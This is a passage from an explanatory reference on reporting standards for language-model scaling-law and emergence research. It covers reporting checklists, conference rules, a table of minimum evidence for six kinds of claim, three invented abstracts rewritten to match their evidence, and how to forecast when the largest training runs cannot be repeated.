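Researchers should report which checkpoints they measured, on what text, with what metric, and whether they altered the scores afterwards. A reader could then spot a change of metric or validation text that might explain a surprising trend. Li and colleagues found that adding checkpoints from partway through training sometimes made the fit more stable, but not reliably. Choshen and colleagues had recommended such checkpoints because they improved forecasts. Stability and forecast accuracy are different tests, so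 both results can be right.

The last part covers the penalty for errors, the fitting program and its starting points, any runs left out, and how the researchers checked the law. Reporting these details would have helped expose the fitting program that stopped too early in the Chinchilla study. Li and colleagues started their program from the published Chinchilla constants and got almost the same numbers, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Researchers should therefore be suspicious of a fit that ends close to its starting point.

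A complete checklist doesn't make a law correct. In the example checklist for their own work, Li and colleagues say they checked correctness only by comparing their results with published laws. That answer is useful because readers can learn from it that nobody has tested the new fits on larger models.

### Statistical tests and claims of emergence

*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) examined language-model research more broadly, assessing over 2,000 papers from 2020 to 2024. The criteria included statistical tests, the model version, an error breakdown and a limitations section. De Wynter also recorded whether each paper claimed state-of-the-art results, reasoning or emergent abilities. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and about 92 percent were correct in samples that de Wynter checked by hand.

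Only a quarter of the papers claiming both state-of-the-art results and emergent abilities included statistical tests or error breakdowns. The exact share is uncertain because some papers may have been mislabeled. If 8 percent of labels were wrong in each direction, a true share of 20 percent would appear as 25 percent. Among papers reporting state-of-the-art results, claims of emergence and statistical tests both became less common from 2023 to 2024.

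Disputes about emergence would be easier to settle if authors defined the term formally, as de Wynter recommends, because readers would then know what evidence to look for. More significance tests would help less and would leave most of these disputes unsettled. For example, a test could show that GPT-3's improvement on three-digit addition was not due to chance in the choice of sums, but few people doubt that, and they still wouldn't know whether the improvement was abrupt or whether another training run would repeat it.

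### What conferences require

The main evidence that conference rules work concerns limitations sections. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics have required them since 2022, and de Wynter found a 40 percent increase in papers with such a section from 2021 to 2022, after which the share stayed steady. This is consistent with the requirement having worked, but de Wynter did not compare conferences with and without the rule, and recorded only whether a section was present, not its quality. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on checklists, which mostly measures the quality of reporting and not whether anyone reproduced the results.

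NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has a more detailed checklist. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, describes the 2024 version as 15 questions. Authors must give readers a reasonable way to reproduce the work, but they don't have to release code. Detailed instructions or a released checkpoint can be enough. The instructions reproduced in *paper information checklist* also let authors omit error bars that would take too much computation, as long as they say so.

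In 2021, the checklist's only question about statistics was whether authors reported error bars, for example across random seeds. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, considers this reasonable but criticises the addition of statistical significance in 2023. His preference makes sense for scaling research, because variation between seeds limits how closely any curve can fit, while significance tests often address questions that researchers don't have.

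NeurIPS (2026) also has authors choose a contribution type, with separate types for theory and negative results. This should help reviewers avoid judging a proof as if it were an experiment. None of these rules is specific to scaling laws or emergent abilities, so a paper could follow all of them and still fit a curve with no floor, or infer a jump from three model sizes.

General reporting rules can still prompt full answers. In its completed NeurIPS checklist, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) points readers to its architectures, training settings, fitting procedure, use of seeds and fitted constants. These include many of the details that Li and colleagues found missing from other papers.

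### Minimum evidence for six claims

The following table is this reference's own arrangement of requirements from several sources, and no conference has adopted it. The sources include the checklist by Li and colleagues, de Wynter's criteria, Zhilin Zhao's labels for mathematical results, and the experiments on metrics, seeds and mechanisms.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
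| Proved in a stated model | Exact assumptions and a full proof, with any heuristic steps labelled | Whether the assumptions hold for real language models |
| Fitted within a measured range | Results of all runs, including excluded ones; definitions of size, data and compute; the formula and fitting method; a comparison with a rival formula; an uncertainty range | What happens outside the range, and why the curve has that shape |
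| Confirmed at a held-out scale | A prediction with a margin, made before anyone knew the larger model's result; the runs and formula behind it; all other forecasts the team made | Even larger scales and other training recipes |
| Observed on a benchmark | The model versions, items, prompts and metric; the number of items and attempts; a check for contamination | Whether size caused the difference, and how the models do on other tasks |
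| Abrupt under several metrics and seeds | Closely spaced model sizes with many seeds each; metrics chosen in advance, including a continuous one; enough items to detect rare successes | Whether the change is a true discontinuity, and what causes it |
| Explained by a tested mechanism | An internal feature that predicts the behaviour; a test in which removing it harms the behaviour more than removing a comparable part does | Whether other models or runs use the same mechanism |

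The minimums involve judgement. For example, no source sets a number of seeds that is enough for every task.

Each row covers a different claim, and a study does not have to satisfy one row before moving on to the next. Nanda and colleagues tested a mechanism for modular addition mainly in one small network, so their evidence is strong on the mechanism but does not support any scaling law. The Marin team's Delphi forecast succeeded without any proof of why loss follows a power law, and training more models would not provide one. Some claims do share evidence. For instance, a study that forecasts from a fitted curve must report the details of the fit as well as the later test.

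### Three abstracts, rewritten

The following abstracts are invented. The first is about a scaling law:

> Code models follow a universal scaling law. In eight models with 20 million to 600 million parameters, loss falls as a power law of model size (R² = 0.998). A model with 100 billion parameters will reach a loss of 0.62.

Suppose that the researchers trained each size once, used the same recipe throughout, and fitted a formula with no irreducible loss. Their evidence supports this version:

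> We trained eight code models with 20 million to 600 million parameters, one run per size, with the same training recipe. A power law with no irreducible loss closely fits their losses (R² = 0.998). We did not compare it with other formulas or test it on larger models.

The researchers must remove the word "universal" because results from one recipe can't show what would happen with others. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law*, reviewed over 50 studies and concluded that scaling laws do not always carry over between architectures and training strategies. The researchers could keep their prediction for a model 167 times the size of the largest one tested if they added a margin of error and called it an untested forecast. The rewritten abstract still doesn't meet the table's minimum for a fitted law, but readers can now see that it lacks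 a rival formula and an uncertainty range.

The second abstract claims an emergent ability:

> Planning emerges suddenly at 7 billion parameters and cannot be predicted from smaller models. Our models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters score 0 percent on a planning test, while our 7-billion-parameter model scores 42 percent.

Here, suppose that the test had 50 problems, with credit only for a completely correct plan, and that the researchers trained one model of each size. A better version would be:

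> We tested one model at each of three sizes on 50 planning problems, giving credit only for completely correct plans. The models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters solved none. The model with 7 billion parameters solved 21, or 42 percent (95 percent interval: 29 to 56 percent). We did not test other seeds, sizes in between or metrics that give partial credit.

A model with a true accuracy of almost 6 percent would get all 50 problems wrong about one time in twenty, so the smaller models may have had some ability. The researchers also made no forecast from the smaller models, so they have no evidence that forecasting would fail.

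The third combines a proof with a claim about a mechanism:

> We explain how language models scale and how they learn arithmetic. We prove that loss falls as D^(−0.5), where D is the amount of data. In a 1-billion-parameter model, 40 neurons become active shortly before arithmetic scores rise, which shows that these neurons produce the ability.

If the proof is about linear regression and the researchers only observed the neurons, they could write:

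> We prove that the loss above its floor falls as D^(−0.5) in linear regression on data with a specified power-law spectrum. We do not test whether this applies to language models. In one training run of a 1-billion-parameter language model, 40 neurons became active shortly before arithmetic scores rose. We do not know whether the model needs these neurons for arithmetic.

To claim that the neurons matter for arithmetic, the researchers would need to show that removing them reduces arithmetic performance more than removing 40 other, equally active neurons does.

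### When nobody can repeat the largest run

Developers can reasonably object that they can't afford to repeat their largest training runs. Cost estimates by Czech and colleagues imply that Llama 3's largest run cost roughly $20 million, so 50 seeds would cost about a billion dollars. That is a good reason not to require many seeds at the largest scale, but a study should still report its fitting method and the losses of its smaller runs. The Chinchilla paper left those losses out, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover them from a graph.

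Smaller runs take much less compute to repeat. Fifty runs that each use a thousandth of the main run's compute add only 5 percent to the compute used. They show how much results vary between seeds at that scale, although the variation may be different in the largest model.

A forecast published in advance makes a single large run much more informative. It should specify the quantity, the test data, the training recipe, the formula and what would count as a miss. Its margin of error should be narrow enough to distinguish between competing curves. In the earlier worked example, the three curves fitted to small models predicted losses of 1.58, 1.76 and 1.85 at 100 billion parameters. A forecast of 1.76 plus or minus 0.2 would be correct under any of them, but with a margin of 0.03 it would be correct only under the second. Publishing the forecast beforehand is better than keeping a private record.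 OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 finished training, but outsiders have to trust its later account of them.

A successful forecast of one quantity may not support a claim about another. *ScAn-Bench* tested several methods at 20 times the largest compute used for fitting and averaged the results over 10 seeds. The Chinchilla formula generally predicted loss better than a simpler power law, but did not have the same advantage in predicting the best model size. No combination of methods was best on both language models and image-text models.

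These tests took little compute because the benchmark replaces most training runs with predictions from a statistical model, fitted to checkpoints from about 1,000 real runs for each type of model. Estimating the results of 100 language-model runs took 17 seconds on ordinary processors, compared with about 3,500 GPU-hours to train the models. Researchers can use these predictions to compare fitting methods repeatedly. The predictions can't confirm a scaling law beyond the range of the real runs, and the benchmark's largest language models have only about 1 billion parameters.

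When a study releases its model checkpoints, other researchers can test the same model with more questions or another metric, or remove a proposed mechanism from it. But they can't learn from the checkpoints what a second training run would have produced.

When the budget allows only a single run, the uncertainty range should account for random noise, the choice of curve, and other fits of the same formula that match the data almost equally well. Suppose a researcher in the worked example had chosen the exponential curve and allowed only 0.02 for variation between seeds. The forecast at 100 billion parameters would be 1.83 to 1.87, which excludes the true value of 1.76. The range across all three curves, 1.58 to 1.85, would include it. If the range is too wide to guide a decision about model size, the developer knows that another medium-sized run is worth paying for before the largest one.
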